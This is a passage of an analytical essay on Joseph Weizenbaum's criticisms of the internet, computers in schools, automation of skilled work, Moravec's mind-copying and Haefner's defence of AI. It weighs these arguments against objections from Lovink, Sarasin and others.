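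Weizenbaum's most famous remark about the internet sounds harsher than his full statement. In 1999 *The New York Times* quoted him as saying that it "is like one of those garbage dumps outside of Bombay", where people crawl all over and may find a bit of aluminium or something they can sell. After his death, obituaries in *The Wall Street Journal*, the gossip site Valleywag and elsewhere repeated the line. The blog Wordyard found a letter in which Weizenbaum had completed the quotation for the newspaper. He had added that the internet also held "gold mines and pearls", which "a person trained to design good questions can find". In the Ulm lecture, too, he says he uses the internet every day and doesn't consider it a scrap heap.

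Wordyard's blogger found the letter through Google and says he would never have found it on his own, so he thinks Weizenbaum was too quick to dismiss the help machines can give in finding the pearls. He is right that machines help, but the obituary writers had Google too and still printed the short version, presumably because they didn't think to ask whether there was more.

### Lovink's objections

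Lovink doesn't want any professor, editor or programmer to decide for everybody what is nonsense. He thinks many people should share the task, in a culture that respects differences of opinion. He writes that we don't complain to a librarian about the number of books. We have learned to browse, or we ask for help. He therefore favours better search tools and more media literacy. He objects that Weizenbaum teaches people to distrust their screens without saying whom they should trust instead.

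Weizenbaum can answer the first objection by saying that every reader does the interpreting, so no central authority has to separate sense from nonsense. But this answer undermines his own figure. If a text becomes information only when somebody interprets it, it isn't nonsense in itself either, so he can't leave the judgement to readers and also decide the result for all of them in advance. A list of bus times in Ulm, for example, is useless to nearly everyone but exactly what one traveller needs.

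Weizenbaum's account of interpretation also doesn't explain why he regretted the lack of an editor, since an editor chooses before any reader can. Lovink noticed that the book never asks why the first programmers didn't provide one. He guesses that they built computers to calculate and didn't foresee that people would use them as a medium. This is plausible for the 1950s, but users of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, were sending each other messages by the early 1970s. They were mostly researchers in a small field and may have seen no need for an editor. Weizenbaum took part in early work on the ARPANET, so he was well placed to say this or to correct Lovink's guess.

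Weizenbaum says more about trust than Lovink gives him credit for. He found the German word for media literacy, *Medienkompetenz*, pompous, but he describes the skill in the 2006 book. He says people have to learn to listen, not just hear, and to interpret what they read. They should also remember that somebody selected and arranged whatever appears on a screen, and did so for a purpose. This view is close to that of Lovink, who blames poor education and a declining ability to think critically. But readers need more than these habits to decide what to believe, because someone who distrusts every screen equally can't tell a medical journal from a quack's website.

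Weizenbaum has least to say about power, which is surprising for someone who insisted that he was a critic of society and not of computers. Lovink thinks educated people complain about chatter when they should worry about who will control an increasingly centralised network. Search engines rank pages by popularity and not by truth, he writes, and Google's main aim is to watch users and sell the resulting profiles. Even a person who asks an excellent question sees the results in the order the company's ranking gives them.

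Lovink also expected search engines to take questions in ordinary language, though he doubted that their designers would want to decide what was nonsense. People now ask chatbots such questions and get one finished answer instead of a list of pages. Chatbots are much closer to an oracle than the search engines Weizenbaum knew, and the companies that train them have to decide much of what counts as a sensible answer.

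### "Virtual" and the pseudo-encounter

Weizenbaum doubted that the internet was much better at bringing people together than at informing them. His reasons go back to the word "virtual". In the 2006 book he describes how scientists borrow an everyday word for a special purpose, after which it returns to everyday language as a fashionable word that has lost both meanings. The literary scholar Uwe Pörksen had called such terms "plastic words". "It was virtually night" used to mean that it wasn't night but had everything one associates with night. Whether something is virtually the same therefore depends on the purpose. Matzat gives the example of a criminal who needs darkness and can make do with a thunderstorm, while an astronomer could not.

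Weizenbaum thinks that people who say they can be "virtually" somewhere are leaving something out, and that they learn not to notice this by using the word. He applies this to friendships that start online. Defenders of the internet say it lets people who would otherwise never have met get to know each other. He replies that they don't get to know each other now either. In what he calls a "pseudo-encounter", they send emails back and forth and are mainly occupied with their computers.

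Suppose two people meet in an online gardening forum, write to each other for six months and then arrange to meet at a railway station. Each would already know a good deal about the other, such as that her mother is ill or that he can't take a joke. This counts against Weizenbaum's view, which implies that they would arrive as strangers. She might still be surprised to find that he is rude to waiters, which no number of messages would have revealed. Weizenbaum's analysis of "virtual" predicts that the messages would leave something out, but it doesn't follow that the two hadn't got to know each other. By the same analysis, whether writing is enough depends on its purpose. It can be enough to learn what somebody thinks, but it is no substitute for sitting beside somebody who is dying.

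His account of information makes the sharp line even harder to defend. Two people who talk face to face also exchange signals, and each interprets them in light of experiences the other hasn't had. Weizenbaum accepted this, remarking in his book with Haefner that he had laid his head on the same pillow as his wife for 33 years and still couldn't read her thoughts. Meeting in person gives people far more to interpret, but they still have to interpret it. Letters leave out as much as e-mails do, yet his correspondence with Mumford was hardly a pseudo-encounter.

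Matzat takes his side and uses MySpace, an early social network, as an example. Most "friends" there barely knew each other, yet she found that people might demand to know why she had ignored their request or removed them from her list. She thinks such users confuse the virtual with the real. But if being removed hurts someone, something real has happened between two people, even if they weren't really friends.

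### Computers in schools

Weizenbaum thought children, too, were losing something when they learned about the world from a screen. In the 2006 book he says that a screen presents knowledge only as a model or simulation, which the viewer takes in almost without effort. Since learning takes effort, he wanted schools to do as many real experiments as possible.

In the Ulm lecture he predicts that within five years even politicians will recognise the networking of schools as a huge catastrophe. His main argument is that schools have limited money and hours, so anything new pushes something else out. He says that schools were closing their libraries and dismissing the librarians to pay for computers. According to the Slovenian reviewer, when he asked teachers what they would give up, nearly all of them chose history. Weizenbaum believes that every school's first priority should be the pupils'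 own language. He argues that children who can express themselves clearly can also think critically, and so interpret the signals they receive.

People often told Weizenbaum that children would need computers to find jobs. He answered that the modern world also depends on electric motors, yet nobody thinks every child must study them. He expected computers to disappear from people's minds in the same way. An airline pilot who had never heard of "rebooting" once showed him the fuse of the aircraft's main computer, which pilots pulled out and put back when something went wrong. Weizenbaum was right that most jobs require little knowledge of how computers work. But the comparison with motors fits badly with his own account of information, because people have to interpret information, unlike a motor. If the internet is of little use to people who can't ask good questions, schools have a reason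 to teach children how to ask them online.

Weizenbaum was inconsistent about how bad computers in schools were. In 2005 he told a Potsdam newspaper that using them was a great mistake and a "cultural catastrophe". He said that Google seemed to answer every question, and that pupils who pasted essays together from the internet lost their integrity and forgot how to write for themselves. The 2006 book is milder, if the Slovenian reviewer describes it correctly. By that account, it says schools should certainly introduce children to computers from the start, and that an IBM program for teaching children to read is the right way to begin. It also says all teachers should explain the technology's social side, which children don't learn at home.

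The two positions are partly compatible, since a reading program serves Weizenbaum's first priority. But he couldn't consistently condemn computers in schools without exception and also recommend one for children learning to read. The 2005 remark was probably an overstatement, like the garbage dump without the pearls. In both periods he cared more about why schools were failing. He told ben-Aaron in 1985 that even if computers raised reading scores, we would still have to ask why Johnny can't read, and might discover that he comes to school hungry. That is a good question, but a program that taught a hungry child to read would still have been useful.

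Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested something close to his claim about effort in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school different kinds of help with mathematics exercises. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot, based on the model GPT-4, scored 48 per cent higher in practice than pupils without one, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without AI. The lower exam scores fit Weizenbaum's claim. Other pupils used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answers. They did better still in practice and about as well in the exam as pupils who had used no AI, which gives schools little reason to replace their books with a chatbot.

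## Machines in place of people: work, understanding and the promises of artificial intelligence

Weizenbaum thought people expected too much of computers because computer scientists had taught them to. Matzat reports that Weizenbaum, in his 2001 collection, calls the early experts wildly irresponsible in what they told the public. They described the computer as a "giant brain" and a solver of problems, and one early program was named the General Problem Solver. He thought a mathematical result by Alan Turing had added to the confusion. Turing had shown that a single machine, given the right program, can do whatever any other computer can do. Many people took this to mean that a computer can solve every problem, although Turing's 1936 paper also described a problem that no such machine can solve.

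### The parking space and the Vietnam War

In the 1984 book Weizenbaum objects to the word "problem" because it implies that somebody only has to apply the right method. He gave an example in a lecture in Mainz in 2000, which Matzat quotes at length. A driver has left a car where it can't stay overnight. The driver compares the present situation with the desired one, a car in a legal space, and asks what tools there are for getting from one to the other. Finding an empty space becomes a subproblem with subproblems of its own. The General Problem Solver, which Herbert Simon and two colleagues wrote in the late 1950s, worked similarly. It compared the current state with the goal and selected an operation that would reduce the difference. If it couldn't yet carry out that operation, making it possible became the next goal.

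Weizenbaum explains the Vietnam War by the same procedure. The present situation is that South Vietnam may become communist, and the desired one is that the North Vietnamese stay where they are. The available tool is an army, but it isn't good enough, so the Americans send advisers to improve it. The North Vietnamese may shoot the advisers, so the Americans send troops to protect them, "and then we have the Vietnam War".

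The last step is close to what happened, since the first American combat battalions landed in March 1965 to guard an air base. Each step makes sense given the one before, and nobody ever has to ask whether the original goal is worth a war. But governments entered wars in this gradual way long before computers, so the example doesn't show that computing taught politicians to think like this. Calling something a problem also doesn't prevent people from giving up, as a driver who can't find a parking space may do by selling the car.

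The two cases differ in a way that helps Weizenbaum more, because the North Vietnamese had a goal of their own and a parked car has none. A technique can help once people agree on what would count as a solution, but in a political conflict they often disagree about that. Weizenbaum says in the same lecture that computers can't solve social and political problems at all, and only turn them into different ones until people imagine that the original problems have been solved. This is too strong, because some political disputes are partly about facts that a computer can help establish. A computer can't settle whether a city should favour drivers or cyclists, but it can show how long each plan would keep them waiting.

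### The worker's skill and the doctor's patients

In the 1984 book, according to Matzat, Weizenbaum welcomes machines that take over hard labour such as English coal mining. He adds that owners install them to make things more cheaply, not to make work easier, and he recalls the misery of Manchester around 1840.

Weizenbaum was more worried about what computers take from skilled workers. In his account, a worker's knowledge and ability, the best things he has to sell, are lured out of him and built into a machine, and he is then reduced to operating it. Suppose a machinist costs a firm 40,000 marks a year. Engineers record how he works and use the recording to program a lathe that costs 25,000 a year to run. The firm saves 15,000, partly thanks to his skill, and dismisses him. His wage was his only share in what the firm earned, so he gets none of the saving. Weizenbaum accepts that investors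 should earn something for risking their money, but says the machinist also made an investment, namely himself. If workers could count their labour as an investment, they might have a say in technical changes and benefit from them.

His second argument concerns the whole economy. Factories need workers to run the machines and to buy the goods. A firm that dismisses its workers saves money, but if all firms do so, they lose their customers.

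The two arguments support different policies. If the machinist deserves a share because the lathe contains his skill, an apprentice who would have had his job next year deserves nothing, though she loses her living too. The argument about customers also covers her, but its forecast has been poor so far. Firms can pass on their savings in lower prices, and owners spend money too. Employment in the United States has grown by about half since 1984, although computers eliminated some skilled trades, such as typesetting. The argument about skill has become more relevant because companies train language models on text that millions of people wrote, mostly without paying them. This is close to what Weizenbaum meant by luring out a skill.

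Some workers keep their wage but lose interest in their work. In *Der Spiegel's 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum*, the debate with Haefner, Weizenbaum describes a country doctor near Boston who knows all his patients by name. The doctor buys a computer system for diagnosis because he thinks it would be wrong to deny his patients any technical help, and because he could see more of them in less time. A year or two later he finds that he is bored, hardly cares about his patients and mainly serves the program. Haefner answers that such a system might relieve the doctor of routine examinations and leave him more time for patients as human beings.

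Weizenbaum made up the story, so it isn't evidence that this happens. But it gives a reason to doubt Haefner's answer. The doctor bought the system partly to see more patients, and if he fills the time he saves with new appointments, he won't have any left for conversation. That would result from his decision or his employer's, not from the program itself.

### Copying a person

Hans Moravec, who ran a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to replace everybody. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, his *New Yorker* review of Moravec's book *Mind Children*, Leithauser (1989) describes the forecast as a new branching of the tree of life. Moravec was quite certain that the new forms would soon "mature into entities as complex as ourselves".

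In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage*, a lecture he gave in Klagenfurt, Austria, on 1 February 1990, Weizenbaum read the same book as an announcement that humanity would disappear. Within forty years, he said, robots were supposed to realise that they could manage better without us. He quoted Moravec's view that a person is a pattern and a process in the head and body, and that the rest is "mere jelly". On this view, a person survives if a computer keeps the process going. Weizenbaum explained the appeal of the idea by comparing a person to a Beethoven quartet on a compact disc. The recording is one very long number, so the thousandth copy of a copy sounds exactly like the first. A person stored as a number could be copied whenever a part rusted, and would never have to die. Weizenbaum's MIT colleague Marvin Minsky liked to say that God had been a mediocre engineer and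 that people should be able to do better.

Moravec supported his view with a thought experiment. A robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation, checking each time that the patient notices no difference. At the end the brain is gone, but the patient is still talking. Anybody who denies that the patient survived should be able to say at which layer the patient died.

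In the 2006 book, Weizenbaum replies that no finite chain of bits can represent a human being without leaving out something essential. His reasons, given in Klagenfurt, were that people know a great deal they can't say, which is why poets are always frustrated, and that the body helps to make the mind. A hand on the shoulder means one thing to someone who has been arrested and another to a lover, and only someone with a shoulder can know either meaning.

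Weizenbaum's point about what people can't put into words doesn't work against Moravec, whose surgeon doesn't ask the patient to say anything. The compact disc in Weizenbaum's own example stores the way a cellist leans on a note, even though the cellist couldn't describe it. The disc also leaves out some things, such as very high frequencies, but no listener misses them. Weizenbaum's argument therefore depends on his claim that something "essential" is missing, and he never says what it is.

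The point about the body is better because it shows what a person would lose along with Moravec's "jelly". A copied pianist without hands would soon be a very different person. But Moravec could give the copy a robot body, and Weizenbaum's answer, that an artificial shoulder isn't the same, only repeats his conclusion. Perfect copying is a bigger problem for Moravec than either point. If a computer can run one copy of the pianist, it can run two, and they can't both be her. If she is still alive next door, it is hard to see why she should count the copies as her own survival.

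### The "final solution"

The title of the Klagenfurt lecture means "Artificial intelligence as the final solution of the human question". It echoes the Nazi name for the murder of the European Jews, and Weizenbaum tells his listeners he is well aware that their country took part in it. He says his colleagues want to create a better world, and that their plan requires humanity to vanish. He doesn't think the plan will work, but he considers that unimportant. He has read about 25 reviews of *Mind Children*. The reviewers all asked whether the robots it describes were possible, and none asked why intelligent people wanted them or why society paid for the research. He fears the idea more than the robots, because a nuclear war may seem less terrible to people who believe that humanity is going to disappear anyway.

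In an interview printed with the lecture, Weizenbaum defends having compared Moravec's book with *Mein Kampf*. He says that in the 1920s people also found Hitler's ideas too absurd to worry about. He still wouldn't tell Harvard University Press not to print Moravec's book, and he admits that he is contradicting himself somewhat.

Pörksen later told him plainly that he didn't see the purpose of the analogy. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum answers that Moravec obviously doesn't practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror. He says the two share a contempt for human beings as they are and the fantasy of a perfect new man. He adds that the Nazis called Jews vermin before they murdered them. Minsky called the brain a "meat machine", and Weizenbaum thinks people who lose respect for one another in this way become capable of any cruelty. He makes a similar point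 in the 2006 book, where he says that attempts to breed better people are behind us but that he doesn't know whether they will return.

The comparison with the Nazis is wrong as a description of Moravec's forecast. The Nazis picked out and killed millions of people, while Moravec didn't call for killing anyone and expected people to move into machines or fade away like elderly parents. The argument about metaphors also has a gap. "Vermin" sets one group apart, while "meat machine" applies to everybody, including Minsky, and it leads to cruelty only if a person also believes that it doesn't matter what happens to a machine that can suffer. Seeing people as more than machines doesn't always prevent cruelty either, since many slave traders believed that their captives had immortal souls.

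Weizenbaum had better evidence from a seminar with Minsky, some twenty years before the lecture. He recalls that somebody asked where their loyalty would lie in a conflict between humanity and intelligence in the universe, and that he was the only one who voted for humanity. This is only his recollection, and a seminar vote doesn't commit anyone to anything. But people who think little of value would be lost if humanity died out have less reason to prevent that, and they were working in an influential field. He could have made this argument without the Nazi comparison, and it would have been harder to dismiss. He told Pörksen it was no surprise if a German Jew thought of the comparison, which explains why he made it but doesn't show that it fits.

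Almost everyone who wanted to build artificial people was a man, and Weizenbaum suspected that they were motivated by envy of women's ability to bear children. It is reasonable to ask why there were so few women, but his answer is a guess. Even if it were true of Moravec, it would have no bearing on whether a brain can be copied.

### Haefner's poems

Klaus Haefner was a more difficult opponent because he claimed less. He told *Der Spiegel* that part of our inner life would always remain hidden, so nobody could build "computer humans". He even thought it best to slow computerisation until people had found new sources of meaning, though he saw no majority for this in a democracy. He mainly claimed that people can transfer to a computer any experience they are conscious of and can express in language. He said the rest hardly matters in everyday life.

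Haefner's best argument, in *Der Spiegel's 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum*, is an experiment. He and a presenter from Radio Bremen alternately read out poems by people and by a computer, and the listeners couldn't tell which were which. Weizenbaum replies that this proves only that the audience couldn't hear a difference. He says a poem expresses an idea or a feeling, and a computer has neither. Haefner says he doesn't care what Mozart felt when he wrote a beautiful slow movement, and that Mozart may have been thinking about his unpaid coal bill.

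The radio test is weak evidence, because listeners who hear a strange modern poem once may be unable to tell a good one from a bad one either. But Weizenbaum's theory of information supports Haefner's case. If signals become information only when a person interprets them, the listener gives meaning to the computer's poem in the same way as to Hölderlin's. Weizenbaum can still say that it matters where some texts come from. A woman who wouldn't mind a program writing the bus timetable has reason to be upset if she discovers that one wrote her husband's love letters, however good they are.

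Weizenbaum also describes a mother in the underground who comforts her fallen child with a movement of her hand, and so teaches the child what it means to love. He asks how anybody could teach that to a computer. Haefner agrees that she is ahead of any machine, but what he admires is how much she can do at once. While comforting the child, she is thinking about her stop and watching Weizenbaum smile at her from the opposite seat. Later, as she shops for dinner, she will add up the prices in her head and compare the total with the money in her purse. A faster computer would therefore impress Haefner but not Weizenbaum, who cares that she is the one doing it.

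### What has aged

Sarasin judges that the 1976 book has aged badly, and several of his reasons also apply to the later books. He finds it contradictory to claim that the computer understands nothing and does only what programmers tell it, yet has power over human reason. Weizenbaum had a better answer by 1990, when he said he feared ideas, not robots. On this view, computers have power over people because of what people believe about them. But then the remedy is to correct those beliefs, and it is less clear why anybody should do without the machines.

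Sarasin also objects that Weizenbaum measured modern life against a lost "direct experience", as conservative critics of culture do. The objection applies fully to the 2006 book, where Weizenbaum writes of pseudo-encounters and of screens that deliver knowledge without effort. Sarasin contrasts Weizenbaum with Alan Kay, a computer scientist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. In 1972 Kay imagined a flat portable computer on which two children play a game together. He and Adele Goldberg later tried out simple machines with 250 children, and Kay hoped that computers would become a means of self-expression. A child who programs a drawing is making an effort and having an experience, which Weizenbaum hardly allows for in his remarks about screens.

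Other complaints apply less to the later work. Sarasin says the 1976 book ignores how computers free people from mindless routine, but the 1984 book at least welcomes machines for heavy labour. Weizenbaum had also come to know small computers well. He told *Der Spiegel* that he wrote on one at home and really missed it when it was in the workshop for a week. Even Sarasin thinks one warning is still timely, the one about an artificial intelligence that grows more like our minds and might overtake them.

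### Ability, understanding and permission

Weizenbaum often argues simultaneously that machines can't do certain things, that they don't understand what they are doing, and that people shouldn't give them certain tasks. The evidence for each claim is different.

Weizenbaum's record on what machines can do is mixed. In the Klagenfurt interview, he predicts that a computer will beat the world chess champion within about ten years, through more speed and memory rather than important new ideas. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, largely by speed. But in 1987 he had counted real-time translation among the hopes of a profession suffering from "a kind of mental illness". By late 2026 AI systems translate speech as people talk, discuss novels, write long computer programs and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The sceptics' lists of things computers would never do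 have become much shorter. Nobody has copied a person into a computer, so his dispute with Moravec remains open.

Weizenbaum himself warned against relying on such lists. When Pörksen suggested that people might take comfort in the failures of AI, Weizenbaum called this nonsense. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* he says that nobody should measure human dignity by a machine's abilities, because this makes the machine "the measure of the human being". A person who loses at chess to a phone is worth as much as before, and so is a mathematician whose theorem a program has proved. Weizenbaum remarked elsewhere that somebody who says "but a machine can't do that" may find a few years later that it can.

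The claim about understanding is harder to test. In Klagenfurt Weizenbaum imagines a computer that reads a fairy tale, works out that the little girl is in danger from the bear, and hopes that she escapes. He thinks that only a human being can understand stories in this way. Today's chatbots easily work out the danger, but a chatbot that writes "I hope she escapes" doesn't settle whether it hopes so. Weizenbaum makes a human life a condition of understanding, and his own example of *King Lear* makes that condition look too strict. He says he understood the play at 23, and differently at 40 and at 67, when he had four daughters. So a young man without daughters can understand it to some extent. If understanding comes in degrees, a machine without a human life might have a little of it, or a kind of its own. Weizenbaum's condition rules this out, so no performance by a machine could count against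 his claim, but the claim also gives no way to predict what a machine will get wrong.

Weizenbaum's claim about which tasks machines should be given is the one that better machines weaken least. The 2006 book mentions a version of ELIZA that plays a priest and hears confession. Weizenbaum asks what ordination is supposed to mean if a machine can forgive sins. For a Catholic, this objection holds however good the program is, because only a priest can give absolution. In the same book, Weizenbaum also objects to letting a program conduct a patient's first interview with a psychotherapist. That objection does depend on the program's quality, since a depressed man who would otherwise wait six months might reasonably prefer the program if it helps.

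So people have to decide task by task, and in Klagenfurt Weizenbaum advised starting with the clear cases. Nobody can say exactly when night begins, he argued, but midnight is certainly night. He counts a weapon designed to infect only one race as midnight. His difficult case is the CT scanner, which combines X-rays with a computer and spares some patients a dangerous operation on the skull. At first he calls it sunshine. Then he points out that hundreds of thousands of pregnant American women never see a doctor, ranks the scanner about 79th among his country's medical priorities, and says that one could call it an instrument of the devil because it tempts people to spend money needed elsewhere. He is right to ask what else the money could do. But the British company EMI developed the scanner, and giving it up would not have provided a doctor for any pregnant woman in Mississippi unless somebody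 had also decided to pay for one.
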